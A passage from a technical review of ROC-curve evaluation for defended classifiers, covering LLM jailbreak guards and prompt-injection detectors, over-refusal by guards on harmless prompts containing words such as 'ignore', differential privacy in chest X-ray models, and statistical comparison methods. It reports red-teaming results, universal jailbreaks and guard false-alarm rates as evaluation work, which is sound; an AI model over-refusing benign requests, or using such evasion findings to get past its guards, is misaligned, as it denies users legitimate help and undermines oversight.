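Their final system has two stages. The first is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the language model's internal activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second, larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The first stage can raise many false alarms because it only passes requests on to the second. But an attack that it misses never reaches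 the second stage, so the first threshold limits the TPR of the whole system.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Attempts | Vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Production refusals |
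|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer guards | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and clear. The improvement in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between tests. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on most questions in a field) for the system with two classifiers in sequence. They needed considerable effort and automated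 tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop did not come from the new design. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than either of the two systems before it.

Test sets can overstate the false alarm rate as well as understate it. The researchers set the main thresholds of the first three systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but those systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic.

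### Independent tests of injection detectors

Anthropic reports refusal and attack success rates at chosen thresholds. Two academic evaluations of prompt-injection detectors also report AUC, and both found that a high AUC on one set of prompts is weak evidence that a detector will perform well on another.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors and tested them on several kinds of prompt. The best, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model, had an AUC of 0.998 on held-out prompts similar to its training data. It also caught 98.7% of injections with disguised spelling, although its training data included the same kinds of disguise. The table gives its false alarms at a threshold of 0.5, averaged over five training runs.

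| Harmless prompts | FPR |
|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 1.2% |
| Security-related prompts from public collections | 31.4% |
| Prompts written to resemble injections | 48.1% |
| Harmless prompts from the previous two rows, put into unusual formats | 81.1% |

Moving the threshold did not solve the problem. Among all thresholds that kept F1 on the held-out prompts at 0.95 or more, the lowest FPR Shire and Kim found on the public security-related prompts averaged 22.6%. In one training run, 32% of the harmless prompts in the second and third rows scored 0.9 or higher, in the same range as the attacks.

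These prompts are deliberately difficult, and how much they affect the overall FPR depends on who uses the system. If 1% of an operator's harmless traffic resembled the public security-related prompts, the overall FPR would rise from 1.2% to 1.5%. At a security company where half the harmless traffic resembled them, the FPR would be 16%.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, report TPR at fixed FPRs. One of their detectors uses only the words and word pairs in a prompt. They also tried adding flags for phrases typical of attacks, such as instructions to ignore earlier rules.

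| Test prompts | AUC, words only | AUC, with flags | TPR at 1% FPR, words only | TPR at 1% FPR, with flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.896 | 0.920 | 28% | 28% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.673 | 0.739 | 11% | 11% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious wording | 0.923 | 0.778 | 23% | 1% |

The flags raised AUC on the first two sets but did not change detection at a low FPR. On the third set, they eliminated nearly all useful detection because the harmless prompts contained the same phrases. An evaluator who used only the first two sets would have recommended the flags.

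Fine-tuned language models did better on the second set. RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.868 and a TPR of 44% at an FPR of 1%, while DeBERTa had 0.854 and 34%. The two models therefore differed by 0.014 in AUC but by 10 percentage points in TPR at that FPR.

Both evaluations also tested the same off-the-shelf detector, made by ProtectAI. Shire and Kim measured an AUC of 0.974 on their held-out prompts. Akinrele and Gowda found that, on the third set in the table above, the detector caught no injections at an FPR of 1% and about one in 339 at an FPR of 5%. But on a larger set of conventional injections, it had the highest AUC of the detectors they compared, and the highest TPR at both of those FPRs.

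The low-FPR figures are imprecise because the test sets contain few harmless prompts. The set most like the training data has only 40, so an FPR of 1% allows no false alarms. The other two sets in the table have 384 and 339, so the same rate allows three in each. Akinrele and Gowda also trained their own detectors on just 694 prompts, so the results may understate how well the same methods could perform with more data.

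### Harmless prompts with suspicious wording

The harmless prompts in Akinrele and Gowda's third set come from NotInject, which consists of 339 harmless prompts containing words common in injections, such as "ignore". Every alarm on NotInject is a false one. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) breaks down the false alarms of several guards by the number of such words in the prompt:

| Guard | One trigger word | Two | Three |
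|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |

The false alarm rate of a fourth guard, Granite, rose from 1.77% with one trigger word to 10.62% with three. Each column covers about 113 prompts, so 2.65% is three false alarms. The pattern is consistent across guards, but most of the differences between guards are too small to support a ranking.

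Other tests found much stronger effects. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), inserting a single trigger word into harmless prompts raised refusals by 40–50%, while comparable neutral words did not. The effect appeared both in guards and in language models trained to resist injections. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a model trained this way that refused software documentation explaining how "to ignore whitespace differences".

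A guard that does well on NotInject can still over-refuse elsewhere. The guard ShieldGemma raised no false alarms on NotInject. However, *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and answers from language models, and found that the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content.

Vocabulary is a poor guide to intent. Shire and Kim wrote a list of suspicious phrases and patterns that matched only 3.5% of the injections in their main test set but 22.9% of their difficult harmless prompts.

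### Training a guard on attacks

Developers can fine-tune a guard on new attacks it misses. This is simpler than the adversarial training described earlier, because the attacks stay fixed while the model learns. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tried this on Prompt Guard 2, a small detector from Meta. Before fine-tuning, the detector had an AUC of 0.931 on the new attacks. The harmless test text came from several sources, including Wikipedia.

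| Stage of training | FPR on harmless Wikipedia text | F1 on all sources |
|---|---|---|
| After one pass through the data | 0% | 0.934 |
| After three passes | 47% | 0.941 |

Before training, the guard raised no false alarms on the Wikipedia text. As training went on, it caught more of the attacks hidden in Wikipedia articles but also flagged more harmless articles. Its FPR stayed at or below 3% on every other source. The overall F1 improved slightly, so a developer who chose the version with the best F1 would have picked the one that blocked almost half of the harmless Wikipedia text. Measuring the FPR separately for each source shows this rise in false alarms.

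One way to reduce false alarms is to include fewer attacks in the training data. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) found that this lowered detection more than it reduced false alarms.

Another approach is to add harmless examples that look like attacks. Shire and Kim found that this nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same style as the added examples, with no measurable loss on the ordinary test set. The false alarm rate on security-related prompts from public collections remained far above 10%, even when they added more examples. They did not test adding examples from those collections, which might have worked better.

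### Why two rates do not make a curve

Reports on guards often give one attack success rate and one refusal rate. These describe a single operating point, so readers can't work out from them how many attacks the guard would block at another refusal rate. Suppose a guard blocks 95% of attacks and refuses 0.38% of harmless requests, and its operator wants to cut refusals to 0.05%. If the scores follow the two-normal model with equal spreads, TPR would fall to 85%. It would fall to 91% if the attacks' scores spread twice as widely as the harmless requests' scores, and to 66% if they spread half as widely.

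The same problem affects comparisons between guards. *TRACE* found that Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard missed unsafe content more often than they blocked safe content, while ShieldGemma did the opposite. Without a comparison at the same FPR, this difference may be due only to different thresholds.

Some guards return only a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", so an evaluator has no threshold to adjust. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) warns against judging detectors by AUC alone, citing an earlier version of Prompt Guard that detected some attacks but had a high FPR that limited its usefulness. It also found that detectors could perform much worse against adaptive attacks.

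### Messages, conversations and attackers

The rates also depend on what the evaluator counts as one input, such as a message or a conversation. A guard that wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless messages will interrupt about 1% of harmless 20-message conversations if its errors are independent. If its errors all fall on a few unusual users, those users will face repeated refusals while most conversations are unaffected.

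A difference in units complicates the comparison between Anthropic's two refusal rates. The 0.38% from 2025 came from a sample of conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues describe their 0.05% as a share of queries. If a typical conversation contains several queries, the change of unit may account for part of the gap.

If a guard stops an answer as soon as any token's score passes a fixed threshold, longer answers have a higher TPR and a higher FPR. The guard is in effect using the highest score so far, which cannot fall as the answer gets longer. Cunningham and colleagues limit the rise in FPR by averaging the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one unusual token is less likely to stop a harmless answer.

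Attackers can also try again. If a guard blocks 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 10 has a 40% chance of getting at least one through, and someone who makes 50 has a 92% chance. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance may be lower for someone who repeats a failed approach and higher for someone who learns from each refusal. Repeated attempts also help the operator, who can suspend an account after several alarms.

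For these reasons, both Anthropic studies measure an attack's success by how many target questions it answers, and the 2026 study also reports how long attacks took to find. By the attackers' own estimates, the four universal jailbreaks against the older design took an average of 27 hours, and the only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. These figures reflect what a determined attacker would face better than a per-message TPR does, but they depend on the recruits' skill and cannot be plotted on a ROC curve.

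They also depend on what counts as an answer. When Sharma and colleagues accepted answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, nine of the 113 attack reports on the prototype answered more than six of the ten questions. When they required the same level of detail, no report answered more than five.

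## Privacy noise and restricted outputs

Some attackers want to find out whether a particular person's record was in a classifier's training data, or to copy the model by sending it inputs and recording the answers, rather than to make it err. Operators can respond by adding noise during training or by limiting what the outputs reveal. The noise can damage the model's ranking of inputs. Limiting the outputs leaves the ranking intact inside the system, but outsiders may no longer be able to see it.

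### A limit on the attacker's ROC curve

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can influence the finished model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for failure, often about one divided by the number of records.

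In this section, ε is the privacy parameter, not the perturbation budget of earlier sections. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy and usually a worse clean ROC curve.

The definition also limits the ROC curve of a membership inference attack. Let D contain the record in question, and let S be the models for which the attacker guesses "member". The left side is then the attacker's TPR, and the probability on the right is the FPR. Ignoring δ, the two inequalities give these limits:

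| ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.731 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.953 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

An attack's AUC can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 8 this is about 0.9997, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although real attacks may fall far short of the limit.

### Clipping and noise

The standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), changes each training step:

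1. Draw a random batch and calculate the gradient for each example separately.
2. Scale down any gradient longer than a chosen limit C, the clipping norm.
3. Add up the gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.

Each step uses up some of the privacy allowance, and training stops when the total reaches the chosen ε. Querying the finished model does not use any more of the allowance.

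In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on five collections of chest X-rays. Their networks started from random weights or from weights pre-trained on other images. The table gives AUC averaged over five diagnostic labels and the five collections.

| Pre-training | ε ≤ 1 | ε ≤ 3 | ε ≤ 9 | No privacy |
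|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.521 | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.639 |
| Labelled photographs | 0.668 | 0.701 | 0.726 | 0.846 |
| Unlabelled photographs | 0.732 | 0.742 | 0.754 | 0.857 |
| Chest X-rays, with DP-SGD | 0.772 | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.844 |
| Chest X-rays, without privacy | 0.821 | 0.826 | 0.830 | 0.871 |

Most of the AUC loss has already occurred at ε ≤ 9. Loosening the limit from 1 to 9 recovers at most 0.06 of AUC and removes nearly all of the formal privacy guarantee. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) reports a similar pattern. With pre-training on photographs, AUC fell from 0.888 without privacy to 0.766 at ε = 8.6, and only slightly further, to 0.745, at ε = 1. In the five-collection study, privacy may not explain all of the drop between non-private and private training, because the non-private networks also trained on randomly flipped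 and rotated images.

The loss at a low FPR could be much larger than AUC suggests. Under the equal-spread normal model, a fall in AUC from 0.871 to 0.821 would reduce TPR at an FPR of 1% from 23% to 15%, and a fall from 0.846 to 0.668 would reduce it from 19% to 4%. These figures are rough because the AUCs are averages over different tasks.

The value of ε alone is a poor guide to how much performance will fall. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that performance often remained clinically acceptable near ε = 10 but fell substantially near ε = 1. Yet in *Federated Learning for Thoracic Disease Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, where the training data stayed at separate sites, mean AUC fell from 0.803 to between 0.60 and 0.64 across ε values from 1 to 30.

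### Patient groups and rare positives

In an earlier study, *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise eight findings in chest X-rays from one hospital and reported results by patient group.

| Patients | Training X-rays | AUC, no privacy | AUC, ε = 7.89 | AUC, ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
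| All | 153,502 | 0.897 | 0.874 | 0.831 |
| Male | 100,659 | 0.895 | 0.871 | 0.827 |
| Female | 52,843 | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.839 |
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.865 |
| 30–59 | 42,340 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.852 |
| 60–69 | 36,882 | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.830 |
| 70–79 | 48,864 | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.817 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.813 |

The under-30s were by far the smallest group, but their AUC fell the least. The researchers suggest that younger patients' X-rays are easier to read. Across the eight findings, the loss of AUC was unrelated to the number of examples (a correlation of 0.06). Findings that were hard to recognise without privacy noise tended to lose more AUC.

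None of these findings was very rare, since even the least common had 2,602 positives in the test set alone. The result therefore may not contradict the common claim that rare positives lose most under DP-SGD. When a class had only 50 training images, *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) found that clipping and noise kept the model from learning it at any ε below 10.

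The smallest collection in the 2026 study shows how little signal a rare finding can supply. Of its 12,000 training X-rays, 51 show atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and 1,453 show an enlarged heart. At ε ≤ 1, a training step included on average 0.5 images showing atelectasis and 15.6 showing an enlarged heart. Clipping limits each image's gradient to length C, so even if all the gradients for one finding pointed in the same direction, their sum would average at most 0.5C for atelectasis and 15.6C for an enlarged heart. The noise in that direction had a standard deviation of 2.9C.

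Over many steps the signal adds up and the noise partly cancels, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of steps. Atelectasis would need about 800 times as many steps to reach the same ratio, and every step uses up some of the privacy budget.

Giving rare positives more weight in the loss may not help much. In this collection, each atelectasis label carried a weight of about 234, but clipping still limited the image's gradient to C. Raising C may not help much either, because the noise grows in proportion. *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (2025) found about the same trends for rare classes after raising C tenfold.

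Uneven losses can have causes other than rarity. In *Neither Private Nor Fair* (2020), private training widened the accuracy gap between the sexes by about 5%, even though men made up 30% of the face images. The theory in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) attributes such differences to class imbalance, heavier clipping of groups with large gradients, and the strength of each group's distinguishing features. A small group can therefore lose less than a large one if its images are easier to classify.

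Some changes to training reduce the harm. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) set a minimum for the clipping bound C, because some versions of DP-SGD that adjust C during training can suppress the gradients of minority groups. The minimum significantly improved accuracy on the worst class, but this doesn't show how much AUC would recover. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (2024) found that balancing the classes with privately generated synthetic data worked well, except when the data had many features.

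### What pre-training and more data recover

In the 2026 chest X-ray study, pre-training on X-rays instead of labelled photographs reduced the average AUC loss at ε ≤ 1 from 0.178 to 0.050. A network that already recognises the findings needs only small changes, so the noise does less damage. The advantage may not carry over to a new diagnosis, because the pre-training used the same five labels. On two of the five collections, the best network at ε ≤ 1 was saved after only one or two passes through the private data.

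The privacy guarantee also doesn't cover the patients whose X-rays were used for pre-training. Using DP-SGD for pre-training too extended the guarantee to them but lowered AUC by a further 0.05, though the result was still better than pre-training on photographs.

Training fewer weights helps because DP-SGD adds noise to every weight it trains. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original network and trains small added components. Here it trained 2.2 million weights instead of 49.5 million, which reduces the length of the noise vector to about a fifth for the same σ and C. With X-ray pre-training, LoRA roughly halved the AUC loss on the two collections tested, from 0.038 to 0.018 and from 0.055 to 0.025.

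A larger dataset allows less noise at the same ε, because each record has a smaller chance of appearing in any one training step. For ε ≤ 1, the collection of 12,000 training images needed noise of σ = 2.91, while the one with 137,902 needed σ = 1.06. For models pre-trained on labelled photographs, AUC fell by 0.291 on the smallest collection and by 0.133 to 0.169 on the other four.

The 2024 study also trained a model without pre-training on a much smaller dataset of 975 abdominal CT scans. AUC for detecting pancreatic cancer fell from 0.997 to 0.993 at ε = 8 and to 0.868 at ε = 0.29. The first drop was not statistically significant, but under the equal-spread normal model it means the separation between the classes shrank by 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.17 for the much larger AUC drop on X-rays at ε = 7.89.

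Private training can also leave useful information in the network that its final layer does not use. In *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis*, the network trained at ε = 1 had an AUC of 0.745, but a separate classifier, or probe, reached 0.825 using that network's internal features. An operator could not simply deploy such a probe, because fitting it to the private data without noise would break the privacy guarantee.

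### Rounded scores and labels

An operator can instead leave the model unchanged and release less about each decision by rounding the score or returning only a label. Rounding creates ties, which leave the ROC curve with fewer points.

The seven-input example has positives at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, negatives at 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5. Rounding each score down to a multiple of 0.25 gives the positives 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the negatives 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0. The system still flags the same three inputs, but two positives now each tie with a negative they used to outrank.

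| Released output | AUC | TPR at zero FPR | TPR and FPR at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 0.917 | 2/3 | 2/3 and 1/4 |
| Rounded scores | 0.833 | 1/3 | 2/3 and 1/4 |
| Labels only | 0.708 | 0 | 2/3 and 1/4 |

Rounding scores down to a multiple of 0.25 doesn't change any decisions here, because the threshold, 0.5, is also a multiple of 0.25. Rounding to the nearest multiple would turn a score of 0.4 into 0.5 and change the decision, unless the system applied the threshold before rounding.

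On a large dataset, rounding scores can leave AUC almost unchanged but severely degrade the ROC curve at low false-positive rates. One example is the equal-spread normal model with d′ = 3, where the score is the probability that an input is positive, assuming the classes are equally common.

| Released score | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 0.983 | 75% | 46% |
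| Rounded to one decimal place | 0.980 | 73% | 11% |

Rounding to one decimal place turns every score of 0.95 or more into 1.0, and 0.65% of negatives score that high. Anyone using the rounded scores can therefore reach an FPR of 0.1% only by flagging a random share of the inputs at 1.0. Rounding to two decimal places would leave TPR at 44% at the same FPR.

### Two curves for one system

The operator still has the unrounded scores, so the system's ROC curve hasn't changed. In the seven-input example, the operator can calculate an AUC of 0.917 and raise the threshold to 0.7 to remove the false alarm. An outside evaluator who receives only labels can plot just one operating point, as with the language model guards that return only a verdict.

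The AUC of 0.708 in the table comes from that one point, so it depends on the threshold as well as the ranking. With the threshold at 0.7, the same hidden scores would give 0.833. Comparing either figure with an AUC calculated from full scores would make the classifier look worse when only its output had been restricted.

The operator could give the evaluator more points on the ROC curve by repeating the test at several thresholds. If the operator released each input's label at every threshold, the evaluator could work out a rounded score for each input. Releasing only the overall TPR and FPR at each threshold would avoid this.

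### How much restricted outputs protect

Coarser outputs make attacks harder but do not stop them. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), rounding scores to two or three decimal places weakened an attack that copies models, but the attack still did far better than one using only labels. Attackers could also copy a model from labels alone, but needed many more queries.

*Use the Spear as a Shield* (2020) found that rounding a classifier's outputs to three decimal places had no effect on a membership inference attack, and that rounding to two weakened it only slightly. According to the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), returning only labels makes attacks less accurate, but attacks designed to use only labels still perform well.

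*Use the Spear as a Shield* proposes adding small, deliberately misleading changes to the scores instead. This reduced the attack's accuracy to about 50%, the level of random guessing, without changing the classifier's accuracy. The AUC can still change, because the method can reorder scores on the same side of the threshold. An attack with 50% average accuracy can also still expose a few people's membership. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) cites earlier work that identified the membership of some outliers, fewer than 100 records, with up to 90% precision.

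Restricting the output doesn't make the classifier harder to evade, since an altered input that gets past the threshold still does so when the score is hidden. But it can weaken an evaluator's attack, which, as with gradient masking, makes the ROC curve measured under attack look better than it should.

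## Comparing the curves and deciding whether the trade is worth it

A test set is a sample, so part of any gap between two measured ROC curves is due to chance. An operator considering a defence needs to know how large that part could be, and then has to weigh a loss on clean data, which occurs every day, against a gain that matters only during an attack.

### Testing both systems on the same inputs

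Testing the defended and undefended systems on the same inputs makes the difference in AUC more precise, because some inputs are hard for every classifier. If the systems are tested on different sets, one may get the harder sample. With a shared set, much of that sampling error cancels. Suppose each AUC has a standard error of 0.007, roughly what 500 positives and 500 negatives give at an AUC of 0.95. With separate test sets, the difference between the two AUCs has a standard error of 0.0099. With a shared test set and a correlation of 0.8 between the two estimates, it is 0.0044, so a drop of 0.01 in AUC is 2.3 standard errors instead of one.

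DeLong's test, which Elizabeth DeLong and two colleagues published in 1988, makes this paired comparison for AUC. It gives each positive the share of negatives that it outranks, and each negative the share of positives that outrank it, with ties counting as half. Both sets of values average to the AUC. The evaluator calculates them for both systems and takes the difference for each input. Then

variance of the AUC difference ≈ s₊²/m + s₋²/n,

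where s₊² is the variance of the differences across the m positives, and s₋² is the variance across the n negatives. A difference of more than 1.96 standard errors is significant at the 5% level.

In the seven-input example, swapping the scores of the positive at 0.7 and the negative at 0.6 lowers AUC by 0.083. One positive's value falls by 1/4 and one negative's by 1/3, and the others don't change. The formula gives a standard error of 0.118 for the drop in AUC, so seven inputs are far too few to show that the swap reflects a real loss.

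DeLong's test covers only AUC. The paired bootstrap also works for partial AUC and for TPR at a fixed FPR:

1. Draw positives at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Do the same for the negatives.
2. Keep the two systems' scores for each drawn input together.
3. Calculate the measure for each system and subtract.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is an approximate 95% interval.

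If the evaluator chose the thresholds using the test negatives, they should choose them again each time in step 3. If the test set contains near-copies, such as variants of one malware family or several scans of one patient, the evaluator should draw whole families or patients in step 1. On attacked data, each system is usually tested on its own altered version of an input, and the evaluator pairs the two versions that came from the same original.

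Both methods treat the trained models as fixed, so they don't show whether the defence would have the same effect after retraining from a different random seed. Suppose a developer trains each version five times, and the drop in clean AUC has a standard deviation of 0.005 across the five pairs. The average drop is then uncertain by about ±0.006, even with an unlimited test set. An operator who will deploy one particular trained model may not need this second interval, but one who retrains every month does.

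### A margin for the clean cost

The clean drop, the performance that the defence loses on clean data, can be large even when it is not statistically significant. The table shows three hypothetical tests of TPR on clean positives, with both thresholds fixed beforehand.

| Positives tested | Caught only without the defence | Caught only with it | Clean cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | 6 | 3.0 points | −1.1 to 7.1 |
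| 2,000 | 120 | 60 | 3.0 points | 1.7 to 4.3 |
| 20,000 | 700 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.7 to 1.3 |

Suppose that, of n clean positives, the classifier detects b only without the defence and c only with it. The defence then lowers the true-positive rate on clean data by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

In the first test, the interval includes zero, so the evaluator could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the data are also compatible with a loss of 7 points. With a small enough test set, almost any defence would show no significant loss.

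A non-inferiority test assumes that a defence reduces clean performance too much unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first sets a margin, which is the largest acceptable drop in clean performance. The defence passes only if the whole confidence interval for the drop lies below the margin. The evaluator has to set the margin before measuring anything, because anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin just above it. With a margin of 2 points, the first two defences fail and the third passes, although the third has a statistically significant drop.

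### How many inputs a low FPR needs

If a classifier raises 10 false alarms on 1,000 negatives, its measured FPR is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The width of the interval relative to the measured rate depends mainly on the number of false alarms. With 100 false alarms, the interval is about ±20% of the measured rate. Collecting that many takes about 10,000 negatives at an FPR of 1% and 100,000 at 0.1%.

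A classifier with a nonzero FPR can still produce no false alarms in a test. If the true FPR is q, n independent negatives produce no false alarms with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n, so with 95% confidence the FPR is below 3/n. The table extends the calculation to one and two false alarms.

| FPR to rule out | Negatives needed with no false alarm | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
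| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A detector's true FPR must be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. If its true FPR is 0.005%, it has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 30,000 negatives. The bootstrap cannot replace this calculation, because resampling a test set that produced no false alarms always gives an FPR of zero.

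Attacked positives are often scarcer, since each may need its own compute-intensive search. If a detector catches 20 of 100 attacked positives, the 95% interval for its TPR is about 13% to 29%. A reported gain of 10 points in attacked TPR could easily be noise in a test of that size.

### Crossing curves

If one system's ROC curve lies above another's at every FPR, that system is better for any operator. But curves often cross, and then the choice depends on the FPR at which the system will run.

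Two of the first section's two-normal models have the same AUC, 0.921, but different TPRs at an FPR of 1%. The TPR is 37% when the positives' and negatives' scores have equal spreads, and 66% when the positives' scores spread twice as widely as the negatives'. The curves cross at an FPR of 20%, above which the equal-spread system has the higher TPR. An operator could not choose between the two systems by testing for a difference in AUC, however large the sample, because the areas are equal.

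Partial AUC gives a fair comparison only if the evaluator fixes the range of false positive rates before seeing the curves, since the choice of range can change which classifier scores higher.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

An evaluator who picks each threshold on the test data can match the two FPRs exactly, but an operator has to pick the threshold on earlier data, so the FPR may miss its target. If the operator aims for an FPR of 1% by setting the threshold at the tenth-highest score among 1,000 validation negatives, the true FPR could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%, even if nothing about the inputs changes.

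*ASVspoof 5* (2024) describes a competition that scores fake-speech detectors by a cost combining the share of genuine recordings rejected with the share of fakes accepted. The minimum cost uses whichever threshold works best on the evaluation data, while the actual cost uses one fixed beforehand from the assumed attack rate and error costs. The gap between them is the extra cost of using the fixed threshold (*QBFF*, 2026).

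*WeDefense* (2026) reports the actual cost of two detectors after its developers calibrated the scores on one part of the competition's data. A detector that accepts every recording has an actual cost of 1.

| Detector | Data used for calibration | Evaluation data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.283 | 0.723 |
| SSL-MHFA | 0.047 | 0.224 |

The first detector's reduction in cost, relative to having no detector, fell from 72% to 28%. Some of that drop may come from recordings that were harder to classify at any threshold. Comparing the minimum cost on each part would show whether it does. But *WeDefense* also warns that differences between training and test data can often destroy calibration in practice.

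In a fair comparison, the evaluator sets each system's threshold on validation negatives, freezes it, and reports both the FPR and the TPR on the test data. The defended system may have a slightly higher FPR on the test data than the undefended one.

### From false positive rates to daily alarms

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, of which two are intrusions. At an FPR of 0.1%, a detector raises about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so about 2% of its alarms are real. At an FPR of 0.001%, it raises about one false alarm a day, so about two thirds of its alarms would be real if it caught both intrusions.

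Suppose a defence raises the FPR on this network from 0.10% to 0.15% and the TPR on the day's mix of plain and disguised intrusions from 70% to 90%.

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 100 | 150 |
| Intrusions caught per day | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.4% | 1.2% |

A shift of 0.05 percentage points to the right is too small to see on an ordinary ROC plot, but here it means 50 more false alarms a day, or 125 for each extra intrusion caught.

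The gain also depends on analysts reading the alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested that operators stop trusting an alarm when half of its warnings are false. If analysts skip alarms, the detection rate of the whole operation falls even though the classifier's ROC curve stays the same.

Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon give a starker example in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2006). If one event in 100,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack at an FPR of 1% raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack. They also studied a real detector from a 1998 American military evaluation, where 6.5 events in 100,000 were intrusions. At one operating point, it caught 67% of the intrusions at an FPR of 0.028%, which implies that about one alarm in seven was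 real.

### The break-even share of attacked positives

Suppose first that the two systems run at the same FPR, and that the attack is one-sided. Let f be the share of positives that attackers have altered, L the clean cost in TPR, and G the attacked gain. The defence loses L on the unaltered positives and wins G on the altered ones, so it raises overall TPR when

fG > (1 − f)L, that is, when f > L/(L + G).

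The right-hand side is the break-even share. The same formula works for AUC because, under a one-sided attack, AUC on mixed data is the weighted average of its clean and attacked values.

The table compares the best clean rule with the best robust one in the example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones. How they compare depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Clean cost | Attacked gain | Break-even share |
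|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.078 | 0.177 | 31% |
| TPR at 50% FPR | 2 points | 18 points | 11% |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 24 points | 34 points | 41% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 61 points | 18 points | 77% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 78 points | 6 points | 93% |

If attackers alter half of all positives, the defence raises AUC but lowers TPR at an FPR of 1%. AUC is the average TPR over every FPR from 0 to 100%. Over most of that range, the robust rule catches nearly all clean positives, so the defence loses almost nothing on them and still gains a lot under attack. At the lowest FPRs, the robust rule misses most clean positives and still catches few attacked ones. An operator who can tolerate an FPR of 1% should use the figure of 77%. The AUC figure is lower, at 31%, because it includes higher FPRs at which the system will never run.

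The compromise rule from the same example, which keeps a small weight on each weak feature, is easier to justify. At an FPR of 1%, its TPR is 9 points lower than the best clean rule's on clean positives and 13 points higher on attacked ones, so it performs better overall once attackers alter 40% of positives. The fully robust rule overtakes it only when that share reaches roughly 90%.

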